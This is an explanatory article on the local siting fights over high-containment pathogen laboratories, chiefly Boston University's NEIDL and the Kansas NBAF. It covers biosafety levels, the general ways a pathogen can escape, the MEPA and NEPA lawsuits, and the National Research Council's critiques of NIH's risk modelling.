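# Local siting fights over high-containment pathogen laboratories with global hazards

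## What are high-containment laboratories, and why do towns fight over them?

In high-containment laboratories, scientists study pathogens that can kill people or devastate livestock, in rooms built to keep the pathogens inside. The United States ranks laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and "high containment" means the top two levels. The work leads to vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Few people object to it in principle, but agreeing on where to do it has been much harder.

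The two best-documented disputes are both American. One is over Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL), in Boston's South End, and the other is over the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), a federal animal disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas. Officials approved both buildings through procedures designed for hazards that stay near their source, although some of the pathogens involved could spread far beyond either town.

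### The four biosafety levels

The scale comes from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The current version, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory. Its editors write that they do not intend it as a regulation but recognise that some people use it as one.

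A BSL-1 laboratory needs little more than a bench and a sink, because its microbes are not known to make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 adds restricted access, warning signs and safety cabinets for work that may cause splashes. The University of Richmond's *BSL designations* lists *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections, as a typical microbe for BSL-2, the tuberculosis bacterium for BSL-3 and the Ebola virus for BSL-4.

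BSL-3 mainly adds controls on air. Its agents can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, so the building itself must help contain them. Under the manual's fifth edition (2009), as CDC set it out, workers enter through two self-closing doors, and fans draw air from clean areas towards rooms that may be contaminated, so any leak flows inward. The airflow must not reverse even when equipment fails. Scientists open infectious material only inside a safety cabinet or another physical enclosure. Exhaust air may not recirculate to the rest of the building. It must either leave well away from people and air intakes or pass through HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles. A BSL-3 laboratory can therefore meet the basic standard while venting unfiltered air, although a risk assessment or local rules may require filters.

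BSL-4 does not allow that latitude. It is for agents that are frequently fatal and often have no vaccine or treatment, and for their close relatives until someone shows that those are less dangerous. The federal *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Laboratories* (2021) has 26 pages of requirements and covers two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, staff handle the pathogen through gloves fixed into a sealed box. In a suit laboratory, they wear a one-piece suit with its own supply of filtered air, kept at higher pressure than the room so that air flows out if the suit tears.

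The walls, floor and ceiling of either design form a sealed shell. In a suit laboratory, all exhaust air passes through two HEPA filters in series. Interlocks tie the supply fans to the exhaust fans, since a supply fan running alone would push contaminated air out through any gaps. A worker leaving the laboratory takes a chemical shower in the suit, removes the suit and the clothes under it, takes an ordinary shower and dresses in a separate room. Liquid from sinks, floor drains and the chemical shower is treated, preferably with heat, before it reaches the sewer. Water from the ordinary showers and the toilets may go straight to the sewer.

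This scale is based mainly on danger to people, so it fits animal diseases poorly. Foot-and-mouth disease (FMD), a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, is not a significant human disease, but an escape could be ruinous. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore has its own standard, BSL-3-Ag, which CDC says is needed to protect the environment from economically important pathogens.

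A higher biosafety level does not mean that a pathogen would spread further. NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012), a study of the Boston laboratory, covered thirteen pathogens. It lists the 1918 influenza virus and the SARS coronavirus, both of which have caused international epidemics, as BSL-3 agents. Tick-borne encephalitis virus, which does not pass from person to person, is a BSL-4 agent. Even so, the BSL-4 rooms, which take up 13 per cent of the Boston building, have caused virtually all of the community's concern, according to the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011), a review of the same risk study by a committee of outside scientists.

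### How a pathogen gets out

A release is the escape of a pathogen from containment, whether or not it then infects anyone. Pathogens most often escape inside an infected staff member. Investigators have traced laboratory infections to needles and other sharp objects, splashes, swallowing (from the old habit of sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth), animal bites, and breathing. All of these except breathing are easy to notice, and CDC reports that the noticeable accidents account for less than 20 per cent of recorded infections. Pipetting, blending and spinning liquids produce aerosols, droplets fine enough to hang in the air, which workers can inhale without knowing it.

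The risk to a town after a laboratory accident depends partly on whether anyone notices it. NIH found that needlesticks and near misses typically happen once or more a year in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. A worker who reports a needlestick can go into isolation, but one who goes home without reporting it may cause secondary infections, which people catch from the worker and not directly from the laboratory. For Boston, NIH estimated that a needlestick that nobody noticed or reported would expose a worker about once in 100 to 10,000 years. That range spans a factor of 100, which suggests that the data behind it are weak.

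A pathogen can also escape on a contaminated object, such as a sample tube, a tool or a piece of clothing. Staff are supposed to pass everything that leaves a BSL-4 room through a steam steriliser, a tank of disinfectant or a gas chamber, so an escape by this route requires somebody to skip a step or the step to fail. The risk is hard to estimate, and NIH's contractors left it out of their quantitative model. The National Research Council committee had reservations about the omission and asked them at least to justify it.

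Air can carry a pathogen out of a laboratory if fans or filters fail, so BSL-4 laboratories must have spare exhaust fans and test every filter each year. Pathogens can also leave in wastewater, animal carcasses and bedding, or escape during transport. Those bound for the Boston laboratory are packed in several layers and travel by truck, in some cases after a flight into Logan International Airport.

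The whole building can also fail. NIH reviewed about 300 possible events. Of the accidents inside the laboratory that it analysed in detail, only a severe earthquake could expose the public directly. The last risk is theft, or deliberate release by someone with access. NIH studied this too, but published only an outline of its method because it considered the details sensitive. Laboratories have screened staff for reliability since 2001. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, found that nobody had evaluated whether the screening worked.

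### Why the United States built more of them

In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the attacks of September 11, someone posted letters containing anthrax to targets in the United States. The federal government responded by greatly increasing funding for biodefence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) recounts. By February 2002 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH responsible for this research, had convened a panel of scientists to advise on what to study. The panel concluded that a national shortage of BSL-3 and BSL-4 space was holding the research back. Infectious disease was also part of the case for building. SARS emerged in the autumn of 2002, and a strain of bird flu, H5N1, was making people ill around the same time. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*,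 testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, attributed the expansion partly to the global spread of new infectious diseases.

On September 30, 2003, NIAID announced funding for eleven new laboratories (NIAID, 2003). Two were National Biocontainment Laboratories with BSL-4 rooms, and nine were Regional Biocontainment Laboratories with rooms no higher than BSL-3. Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston each received about $120 million for a national laboratory, while each regional laboratory received between $7 million and $21 million (CIDRAP News, *NIAID funds 11 new biodefense labs*, 2003). The total was more than $380 million (Choi, *Biocontainment labs awarded*). NIAID later funded four more regional laboratories for about $87 million (Infection Control Today, *Large Tularemia Vaccine Contracts Among New NIAID Biodefense Awards*).

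Reviewers scored the universities' applications, and NIAID chose the winners mainly on scientific and technical merit. Choosing a university also meant choosing its location, which in Boston's case was a dense city.

The Department of Homeland Security built the Kansas laboratory for $1.25 billion to replace the ageing Plum Island Animal Disease Center off Long Island, New York, and handed it to USDA in February 2024.

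Other agencies and institutions were building too. By 2008 CDC had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories on its register, according to GAO's 2009 report, as cited in The Scientist. A later GAO report, summarised in Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, found that the expansion had followed each agency's mission and the money Congress had approved, with no government-wide strategy.

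### Who decides

No single body licenses a high-containment laboratory from start to finish. A developer collects separate approvals, each with its own question.

Environmental review comes early. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the effects of a major project, and of reasonable alternatives, before going ahead. An agency that has properly studied a danger may still accept it. Massachusetts has a similar law, the Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act (MEPA). The state's secretary of environmental affairs decides whether a project needs a report and whether the finished report is adequate. Most environmental studies deal with effects such as traffic, noise and runoff, which are certain to occur and fade with distance. A pathogen laboratory is harder to assess this way because its worst effect would come from an event that will probably never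 happen, and the harm might not fade with distance. For the Boston laboratory, NIH considered a complete failure of containment in the BSL-4 rooms and concluded that the risk to the community was negligible. Residents sued, arguing that the reviews had understated the danger and passed over other sites.

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that, under federal law, only registered and inspected facilities may hold. To register, a laboratory must write a biosafety plan that fits the risk of each agent on its registration, with procedures for protecting staff and the public and for destroying contaminated material. It must review the plan and hold at least one drill every year. Inspectors visit before work starts. They come from CDC and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, which run the programme together, according to *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's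 Design*, a July 2026 inspection report by the USDA Office of Inspector General. The inspection service is also one of the two USDA agencies that operate the Kansas laboratory, though its inspectors belong to a separate division. Registration also gives the advisory manual some force, because the inspectors' checklist includes its recommendations.

Whether a laboratory must register depends on the pathogens it handles, not its containment level. A laboratory that works only on tuberculosis, which is not a select agent, needs BSL-3 rooms but does not have to register. GAO found in 2009 that no agency was specifically responsible for biosafety across all high-containment laboratories, and recommended that the president's national security adviser name one body to assess them as a whole. The Congressional Research Service warned the same year that stricter control, such as licensing or limits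 on new construction, might slow the research that the laboratories exist to do.

Cities also have some power over these laboratories. Boston requires a biological laboratory safety permit from its public health commission, and Boston University's *BSL-4 Biosafety Manual* (2014) was part of an application for one. The university needs this permit even if federal officials fund its laboratory and register its pathogens.

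### How far the harm can travel

Some releases would harm only the workers or neighbours directly exposed to them, because the pathogen does not spread from person to person. This is true of anthrax and, according to NIH's analysis, of Rift Valley fever virus. Distance from the laboratory greatly reduces the risk from such releases. NIH calculated that if an earthquake destroyed the Boston building, a person at the fence, about 100 feet away, would take in at most about one infectious unit of Rift Valley fever virus, and people farther away would take in less.

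A livestock epidemic reaches much further. Trucks carry live animals between farms, markets and feedlots in different states, and infected animals spread foot-and-mouth disease along the way. Other countries stop buying meat from a country that has the disease, so ranchers a thousand miles from the laboratory can lose their income even if their herds are healthy.

An outbreak can become a pandemic if each infected person infects more than one other on average (a reproduction number, or R, above 1), because it can keep growing and air travel can carry it abroad. Most of the thirteen pathogens on Boston's list are unlikely to cause a pandemic. NIH judged an outbreak of more than 100 infections unlikely even in a million years for all of them except 1918 influenza.

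For the Kansas laboratory, risk assessors made their most detailed calculations for a livestock epidemic caused by an escape of foot-and-mouth virus. The laboratory also plans BSL-4 work on Nipah and Hendra viruses, which pass from animals to people and often kill them, so a release could cause human disease. NIH assessed Nipah for Boston and thought that the virus probably can spread between people but seldom does, though it found too little data to model the virus. None of this work has begun in Kansas. In July 2026, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the laboratory was operating only at BSL-1 and BSL-2.

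The benefits of a laboratory are far easier to locate than its dangers. Boston University's grant was $128 million, according to the National Research Council. When Duke University won one of the regional laboratories, Duke Today (2003) announced $12 million in federal construction money, to which Duke would add $4 million. Builders, technicians and scientists work at the site. The host community, meaning the people who live near the site and fall under its local government, gets much of this benefit but also bears the local share of the danger. Neighbours can therefore disagree about a laboratory, and one town may campaign for a laboratory that another would go to court to stop.

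Residents can attend a hearing, press the city over a permit or vote out a mayor. Outsiders, meaning people a release could harm who live beyond the jurisdiction that approves the laboratory, mostly cannot. A rancher in Nebraska, for example, has no vote in Manhattan, Kansas. Federal agencies answer to the whole country and could in principle represent that rancher, but they also sponsor the laboratories. NIH paid for most of the Boston building and carried out its federal environmental review. A pandemic would reach people in other countries as surely as it would reach Boston, but they had no formal role in any of these approvals.

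## How did Boston come to have a maximum-containment laboratory in the South End?

The Albany Street site was part of a research park before anyone proposed a maximum-containment laboratory there. In 1965 the Boston Redevelopment Authority, the city's planning agency, adopted a plan that steered the land between Boston University's medical campus and the Southeast Expressway towards medical and institutional uses. University Associates, a partnership formed by the university and a foundation tied to the neighbouring hospital, Boston Medical Center, developed the park. In August 1999 it told the state that it wanted to add a second phase of two research buildings, a parking garage and a helipad, and by 2002 it had largely finished the first group of buildings. This history comes from Spina (2007), in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority*, in which the state's highest court found fault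 with the project's environmental review.

In October 1999 the state's secretary of environmental affairs told the partnership, University Associates, that its environmental report must cover the usual effects of a large development, including traffic, parking, air quality and sewers. Three years later NIAID invited proposals for a national BSL-4 laboratory, and the university offered a site on Albany Street. NIAID awarded the university $128 million on September 30, 2003, and University Associates filed its draft report with the state that day. An assistant secretary had advised that the 1999 instructions still applied, as long as the draft described the changed project and analysed its effects. The draft covered wind, shadows, solar glare and traffic. It mentioned that the laboratory would need a plot once meant for a hotel, but it did not discuss the research or how an accident might affect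 the neighbours.

NIAID had in effect chosen the site when it chose Boston University, but NEPA still required NIH to study alternatives. The National Institutes of Health's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories Record of Decision* (2006) sets two conditions for a site, which NIH justified by limits of money and time. Boston University had to own or lease the site already, and the lot had to have room for a 190,000-square-foot building and a security setback. Four places qualified: Albany Street, the university's Charles River campus, a 210-acre training centre in suburban Tyngsborough, and an outdoor centre in Peterborough, New Hampshire. NIH dropped all but Albany Street before the detailed analysis, calling the others technically inferior, no better for the environment, or less efficient. The only alternative it studied in full was not building the laboratory. Because NIH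 considered only property the university already held, its search could not show whether the South End was a good place for such a laboratory.

Mayor Thomas Menino and Governor Mitt Romney both backed the plan (Miller, *Sparks fly on Boston lab plan*, The Scientist). The case for it was partly economic. NIH expected about 1,300 construction jobs, 660 permanent jobs and $33 million a year in wages, with about a fifth of the wages going to Boston residents. Opposition came first from Roxbury and the South End. Penn Loh, who ran a Roxbury group called Alternatives for Community and Environment (ACE), objected that the area was more densely populated than the area around any comparable American BSL-4 laboratory. Scientists disagreed among themselves. In April 2004, 146 professors at Massachusetts universities sent the mayor and the university's trustees a letter, which had no legal force, saying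 that the risk of human error or terrorist attack was too great to accept (Miller, *NIH sued by Boston biolab foes*).

### What the state and the city approved

On December 1, 2003, the state secretary certified the draft report as adequate. Under MEPA, such a certificate means only that the developer has gathered enough information for other agencies to decide on permits, and the secretary noted that it did not approve the project. For the final report, she asked the developer to evaluate a "worst case" in which the laboratory's containment failed, and to answer the public's comments, in particular a long letter from ACE that pressed for a study of less crowded locations. The court later based its decision in the lawsuit on these two requests.

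University Associates filed the final report on July 30, 2004. Its consultants considered a worst case in which someone dropped a container of dried anthrax, releasing ten billion spores, while every containment system failed. They calculated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore, and concluded that the risk was practically zero. The report did not analyse other locations. The developer replied to ACE only that the country needed such laboratories and that Boston was a centre of biomedical research. It told another neighbourhood group that a rural laboratory would lose the benefit of sharing people and money with the medical campus. The secretary certified the report on November 15, 2004.

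Two city bodies soon approved the plan. The redevelopment authority, which reviews how large projects affect their surroundings and the city's resources, did so in December 2004, and the Boston Zoning Commission in January 2005, according to *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue* (Jahnke, 2006), a report for the university's news service. None of these bodies was responsible for deciding whether the country should put a BSL-4 laboratory in a dense city.

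### The tularemia infections

By then three of the university's own researchers had caught tularemia at work, a bacterial disease whose pneumonic form can kill 30 to 60 per cent of untreated patients. Two fell ill in May 2004 and the third in September. All three recovered, and they infected nobody else, since tularemia does not pass from person to person. Barry (2005), in *Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers*, describes what the Boston Public Health Commission learned. The researchers were working in a BSL-2 laboratory with what they took to be a weakened vaccine strain. The stock, which had come from the University of Nebraska, also contained a virulent strain, a select agent that calls for BSL-3 precautions. Investigators had still not found out how it got there by April 2005, according to CIDRAP News' *Inquiry leaves Boston tularemia mystery unsolved*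 (2005).

The infections also exposed poor safety practices. Of 25 researchers on the floor who counted bacterial colonies, only eight told the commission that they always did so in a safety cabinet. The university did not test incoming bacteria to check that it had received the strain it ordered. The three patients went to three different places for care, and none of their doctors diagnosed tularemia. Barry concluded that if the university had monitored its staff's health properly, it would probably have noticed the cluster earlier and might have prevented the third case.

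The university was also slow to report the problem. On October 28, 2004, the laboratory received test results pointing to it, and the university stopped the work on November 4. It told the state on November 9 and the city on November 10, although state law requires a report within 24 hours of identifying a suspected case. The acting provost of the medical campus could not explain the delay, according to Fox News' *Boston Univ. Confirms Lab Workers Fell Ill*. Kittredge's *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny* reported that the public heard nothing until January 18, 2005, two months after the officials did, and that the zoning commission had approved the BSL-4 laboratory earlier that month.

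Officials kept quiet because the disease is not contagious, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. That was a fair reason not to tell the neighbours to see a doctor, but a poor one for leaving the infections out of a public debate about whether the same university could run a far more dangerous laboratory. The state laboratory had confirmed tularemia on November 12, three days before the secretary certified the environmental report. University Associates did not write to her about the cases until February 11, 2005, explaining that it had not known of them when it filed the report in July. She accepted this, found no evidence that anyone had concealed a material fact, and declined to reopen the review. Her answer did not address the days in November between the university telling health officials about the infections and her certifying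 the report.

Some critics accused the authorities of withholding news of the infections until the public hearings were over. No document in the case proves a deliberate delay, but the sequence of dates made the charge easy to believe, and Kittredge found that the infections and the silence had intensified the dispute. They also weakened the argument in the developer's report, which relied on staff following procedures, because staff at the same institution had routinely failed to do so. B.U. Bridge's *BUMC to step up safety procedures following tularemia infections* (2005) reported that the university responded with more training and unannounced inspections. NIH noted that ten years of the medical campus's records showed no other infection from its BSL-2 and BSL-3 research.

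The city's health commission drew a broader lesson and promised mandatory rules on reporting infections caught at work, along with a staff member to oversee microbiology laboratories. *Disease surveillance in Boston biological research laboratories* (Barry, Gunn and Pendarvis, 2006) described new regulations of this kind the following year. Although the commission had played little part in approving the site, it would make the final decision on opening the BSL-4 rooms.

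### The state lawsuit

After the redevelopment authority approved the project, opponents sued the authority and the developer in state court. *SJC sides with opponents of BU BioLab* attributes the suit to SafetyNet, a coalition of Roxbury and South End residents. The case is named after Klare Allen, the coalition's organiser. The residents argued that the secretary should not have certified the final report. They could not ask the court to judge whether the laboratory was a good idea, because MEPA governs only the information that agencies must have before they act.

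Judge Ralph Gants of the Superior Court ruled for them on August 2, 2006. He cancelled the certification, calling it "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for a decision without a rational basis. *Court Orders Review for BU's Bio Lab* (2006) reported that the university would appeal and considered the review reasonable. In September, the secretary's office ordered the developer to study the release of a contagious pathogen and at least one less crowded location.

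The Supreme Judicial Court, the highest court in Massachusetts, upheld Gants's ruling on December 13, 2007. Its first reason was that the developer's worst case used anthrax, which is not contagious. The consultants had picked anthrax because its spores are hardy and travel well in air. The developer had therefore estimated how many spores would leave the site, but not how many people an infected person might infect. Spina, writing for the court, held that a worst case without any contagious pathogen was "significantly incomplete". State agencies would face quite different problems in a contagious outbreak, and the report gave them no information to plan for one. He listed ways a pathogen could be released that the developer should have considered, including a laboratory accident, an escaped animal, theft, terrorism and a crash during transport.

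The statute requires the secretary to limit a report to issues "likely to cause damage to the environment", so the developer had a serious argument that the report need not cover a release, which it said was not likely at all. The court held that the question was whether a release would be likely to cause damage if it happened, even when the chance of its happening was remote. In terms of probability, the developer wanted to multiply the chance of a release by the chance of harm if one occurred, and stop if the product was tiny. Precautions reduce the chance of a release, but the court considered only the chance of harm if one occurred, which precautions do not reduce and which it judged "extraordinarily high" for a BSL-4 laboratory in a dense city.

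The second, narrower ground concerned the site. The justices admitted that neither the statute nor earlier cases made clear whether "reasonable alternatives" must include other locations or only other layouts on the same land, and they did not settle the question. They relied instead on the secretary's instruction that the developer answer ACE's letter, which had repeatedly asked about other locations. The developer had not even explained why those locations would not work. The residents might well have lost on this ground if ACE's letter had been vaguer or if the secretary had not asked for a reply to it.

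Justice Cordy agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He would have dismissed the appeal because the developer was already doing the missing studies. He also worried about the ruling's effect on hospitals, nursing homes, prisons and food factories, all of which might release a contagious pathogen, and denied that MEPA requires a worst-case study for every remote danger. In his view, the secretary erred by asking for two studies and then certifying a report that lacked them. On that reading, a secretary who never asked for a worst-case study would not have broken the law.

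The two opinions are hard to reconcile. The main one treats a catastrophic outcome as a reason to study a release however improbable it is, while Cordy leaves that choice to the secretary. *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary* (2008), a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, noted that the outcome was unusual because courts normally give the secretary wide discretion. Even the broader reading has a geographical limit, because the statute defines environmental damage as harm to the natural resources of Massachusetts. The court referred to a densely populated city but had no occasion to consider an epidemic in New York or London. The neighboring city of Newton had no part in Boston's zoning or permits, but it submitted a brief to the court.

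The ruling did not stop construction of the laboratory, which was about 70 per cent complete at the time, as Katsnelson (2007) reported in *Another bump for Boston biolab*. But the university could not get permits for BSL-4 work until it had finished another review.

### The federal lawsuit

A second case had been in federal court since May 18, 2006, when several residents and the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental legal group, sued NIH. They claimed NIH had violated NEPA by examining the dangers superficially and ignoring other sites. They also raised environmental justice, the principle that minority and poor communities should not carry more than their share of environmental hazards. The residents, who were Black and Puerto Rican, argued that their neighbourhood already had too many such hazards.

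NIH had already answered this point in its record of decision, arguing that because the laboratory posed negligible risk to everyone, it could not pose a disproportionate risk to any one group. That argument depended on the estimate of negligible risk, which the residents disputed. The university's reply was about procedure. Mark Klempner, the laboratory's director, said in a statement quoted by Miller that the approval process had been "rigorous and thorough" and that the medical centre had complied with every federal, state and local requirement.

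The residents asked Judge Patti Saris to cut off federal money while the case went on. On October 20, 2006, she put off the decision and let construction continue. By then, NIH had promised a new study of releases of contagious pathogens and of less populated sites. According to Miller, in *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*, Saris reasoned that the building could still be used for less dangerous research even if the study ruled out BSL-4 work in the South End. A university spokeswoman called the new study voluntary, but a lawyer for the residents thought the university had agreed to it in order to avoid an injunction.

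Continuing construction during the study protected the public's investment in the building, and most laboratory work does not need BSL-4 rooms. But it also meant that the building was going up on one of the sites while NIH compared it with the others. The university expected the study to take four to six months. NIH published it in July 2012, after nearly six years and a first draft that the National Research Council called unsound.

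Saris ruled for NIH on September 30, 2013, in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (Saris, 2013). The ruling depended largely on the standard of review. NEPA, in the Supreme Court's phrase, prevents "uninformed – rather than unwise – agency action". A judge asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences and reached a rational decision, and defers to it most on technical questions. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that NIH had ignored something important or had no sensible reason for what it did, not just that a better site or model existed.

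Saris deferred to NIH even on very unlikely events. NIH had considered about 300 incidents but analysed only five kinds in detail. The plaintiffs objected that the risks of all the incidents should be added together, and that two could coincide, as when a thief takes advantage of an earthquake. NIH replied that a total drawn from only five scenarios would mislead people and that it could not reasonably foresee such coincidences. Saris accepted both answers because outside experts had supported the method. In the state case, a remote chance had not excused leaving out contagious disease altogether, but Saris had a long study in front of her and allowed NIH to limit what it covered.

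Deliberate release was harder to assess. Following guidance from the Department of Energy, NIH gave no probability for it, reasoning that nobody can know it. NIH argued instead that the consequences of an attack would be no worse than those of an earthquake that released everything in the building. This comparison is reasonable for a bomb, which would release less material than a total collapse, but it is much weaker for theft, because a thief could carry a contagious virus to a crowded place. NIH declined to estimate the harm from such a release because there were too many possibilities. The plaintiffs pointed out that attackers, unlike earthquakes, intend harm, but Saris held that NIH had acted reasonably in following the guidance.

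To check NIH's position on security, the judge read a confidential threat assessment that the plaintiffs never saw, and she demanded evidence that the university was carrying out its recommendations. Under one of the assessment's methods, Boston scored highest of the three sites as a terrorist target because of its population and proximity, but the assessors concluded that, with added protection, the risk would be essentially the same at all three sites. Because the assessment was confidential, the public has had to rely on the judge for this part of the case.

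Saris thought that the residents' argument about buses and subways had "greater force". An infected worker who takes the subway may meet more strangers than one who drives to a laboratory in the country. NIH had not calculated the difference because it found no established method for doing so, and Saris held that an agency need not invent one, so the uncertainty helped NIH. She added that the pathogens most likely to spread on a train were BSL-3 agents, and that Boston already had eleven BSL-3 laboratories. This is a good answer to the charge that the new building would introduce an entirely new kind of hazard, but a weaker measure of added risk, because she counted the existing laboratories without showing which of them, if any, held agents such as the 1918 influenza virus.

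NIH examined environmental justice more fully than it had in 2006. Within ten kilometres of the Boston site, 51 per cent of census tracts had a larger minority population than the national average, against 22 per cent around Tyngsborough and none around Peterborough. NIH acknowledged that poor and minority residents might be more vulnerable to infection because they had worse health and less access to care. But it found direct exposure extremely unlikely, and it expected a contagious disease to spread through an infected worker's contacts, who might not live near the laboratory. Saris held that NIH had considered the issue enough to satisfy the law. If distance gives little protection from a contagious pathogen, that weakens the neighbours' claim to be at special risk, but it also strengthens the case for giving people elsewhere a say.

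Although the judge ruled against the plaintiffs, she credited them with playing an integral part in making NIH meet its obligations. She wrote that the first federal study had involved little public input, whereas the later one drew more than 50 speakers to a single hearing in Roxbury and came with 682 pages of comments and replies.

### The last approvals

The remaining decisions were mostly up to the state and the city. The state's environmental secretary had approved BSL-3 and BSL-4 research in March 2013, and in October the Boston Public Health Commission allowed tuberculosis work at BSL-3 (Barlow, 2013, *Higher-Level TB Research to Begin at NEIDL*). That work began in January 2014.

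Charles Yancey, a city councillor, then proposed an ordinance to ban BSL-4 research anywhere in Boston. This gave the host community's elected representatives their first direct vote in the dispute on the research itself, when the building had already stood for more than five years. Seth Jaffe, a lawyer for the university, centred his case to the council on the claim that no biological research facility had ever had such a comprehensive review (*Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*). He was probably right, but the review had grown that large largely because of a lawsuit in which he had represented the developer.

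In May 2014 the council rejected the ban by eight votes to five. A university official credited the result to the building's safety and security measures. On the day of the vote, Judge Janet Sanders of the Superior Court dismissed the last state challenge to NIH's study, calling the process behind it thorough, as BU Today's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation* reported.

The laboratory still needed approval from CDC and the city's health commission. CDC cleared it for BSL-4 research in December 2016 after more than two years of review. The Boston Biosafety Committee, a panel of experts and residents that advised the commission, held a public meeting on the university's permit request in March 2017, according to Boston University's *Boston Public Health Commission to Consider NEIDL Research Request Tonight*. In a letter that June, the commission told the university that its application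 was generally satisfactory but that the review was not finished (Boston Public Health Commission, 2017).

The commission gave its final approval on December 6, 2017. Scientists could now prepare to work with Ebola and Marburg viruses, though the university's biosafety committee still had to approve each project (BU Today, *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light*, 2017). The laboratory had collected more than 50 permits and approvals, according to The Boston Globe's *Research On the World's Deadliest Microbes will soon begin* (2017).

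The builders had finished in September 2008, more than nine years before the BSL-4 rooms were allowed to open. The two sides disagreed about who had caused the delay. In 2011 the university asked the state to let it start some work early, pleading hardship because nearly $200 million had gone into a building it could not use. The Conservation Law Foundation (2011) replied that the university had caused most of the delay by twice failing to produce an adequate report. The courts' findings support the foundation's claim about the first report. An honest study of contagious disease in 2004 would have taken far less time than the one NIH finally published, which ran to 2,700 pages and compared three sites.

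The laboratory stayed on Albany Street. By the time NIH compared that site with Tyngsborough, Boston University had sold its Tyngsborough land and a charter school was operating there. Judge Saris still found the comparison useful, because NIH could in theory have concluded that a suburb was safer and refused to fund BSL-4 work in Boston. She wrote that choosing the site was not the court's job, though she allowed that "perhaps it would have been wiser" to build somewhere less crowded and that NIH should preferably have taken a hard look at the risks before paying for any research in the building.

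## Does it matter where a laboratory stands if an escaped pathogen can spread worldwide?

When a pathogen spreads easily between people, a remote site can lower the chance of an outbreak, but it does little to limit one that is already established. The best evidence comes from studies NIH conducted in 2007 and 2012, after the Boston lawsuits, comparing the South End with suburban Tyngsborough and rural Peterborough.

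### The 2007 comparison

For the 2007 draft, NIH's modellers simulated the residents of each place moving between homes, workplaces and services. Every run began with at least one person infected. The modellers tried Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia (which causes a severe fever with bleeding) and Rift Valley fever, which mosquitoes carry between livestock and people. Ebola, monkeypox and Sabia infected few people at any site. Rift Valley fever spread more in Tyngsborough and Peterborough, which have more cattle and mosquitoes. *NIH Study Supports South End Location for Biosafety Lab* (Jahnke, 2007), written for the university's readers, reports that NIH concluded the city site was as safe as the others and in some ways safer.

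Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review NIH's draft risk assessment, and the council (2007) found it "not sound and credible". Its committee objected mainly to the choice of viruses. In the model, Ebola, monkeypox and Sabia each had a reproduction number near or below 1, so none could cause a large outbreak anywhere, and a real difference between the sites would probably not have shown up. The committee wanted NIH to study pathogens that spread more easily, such as influenza, SARS and pneumonic plague, which it said scientists often handle at BSL-3.

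Other assumptions hid differences between the sites. The modellers seem to have given each person about ten contacts at workplaces and services, however crowded the area was. They assumed everyone travelled to and from the laboratory by private car, even in the South End. For monkeypox, they assumed the first patient would infect 8.3 per cent of contacts but later patients would infect only 0.03 per cent. They cited nothing to support this 276-fold drop, which made a chain of more than three infections almost impossible.

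Rift Valley fever was the only virus for which the sites differed, and that result was weak too. The modellers assumed there was no livestock in the city. The committee saw no sign that they had checked for live-animal markets, which sell sheep and goats in several large American cities. It also asked whether the mosquito biting rate, more than 260 bites a minute, was a typing error.

The draft described the model's structure in only one paragraph, so outsiders could not repeat the work. NIH had not tested how much the results depended on the model's assumptions. The committee could not tell whether the model could simulate an epidemic, and suggested checking it against ordinary influenza or measles.

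The committee also found the draft's worst-case scenarios inadequate. NIH told the committee in writing that the draft had not tried to define "worst case scenario". NIH said it had left out deliberate release because it was writing the study under federal law and Massachusetts had not made that request to NIH. The committee conceded that a worst case is hard to define, since anyone can imagine something worse. It instead considered whether the scenarios were good enough to compare the sites and describe the laboratory's risks, and decided that they were not.

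The committee expected that the risk to the community might be low at all three sites, but complained that NIH had not done the work needed to know. It also warned readers not to treat its review as a judgement on laboratories in cities. This verdict was narrower than the one described by Klare Allen, who led the opposition and said that the committee had "pretty much confirmed everything we've been saying", according to CIDRAP News' *Panel faults NIH risk assessment for Boston biodefense lab* (2007).

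### Revising the method

The National Research Council (2008) then advised NIH on how to start again. It described four possible results of a release: a few infections that go no further, many exposures with little or no further spread, limited spread that health officials contain, and spread that keeps growing. It asked NIH to consider how population density, disease-carrying animals and local health services would change the likelihood of each. This was a better way to compare sites than by the size of their simulated outbreaks, because it separated the start of an outbreak from its growth.

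NIH hired new contractors, and the National Research Council committee approved their plans in April 2010. In a second letter that year, *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010), the committee said it could not endorse their first analyses as scientifically sound. The contractors had found that SARS was equally likely to spread from an infected person in the city, the suburb and the countryside, but they gave no credible explanation for this surprising result.

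The contractors had also calculated that airborne pathogens would be two to four times more concentrated at the suburban and rural sites, because city buildings stir up the air and dilute a plume. But their software could not model the first 100 metres from the building, so the calculation left out the people most exposed, such as anyone standing at the fence in Boston. The committee thought the contractors were spending too much effort on plumes and earthquakes, since SARS was much more likely to leave the building in an infected worker.

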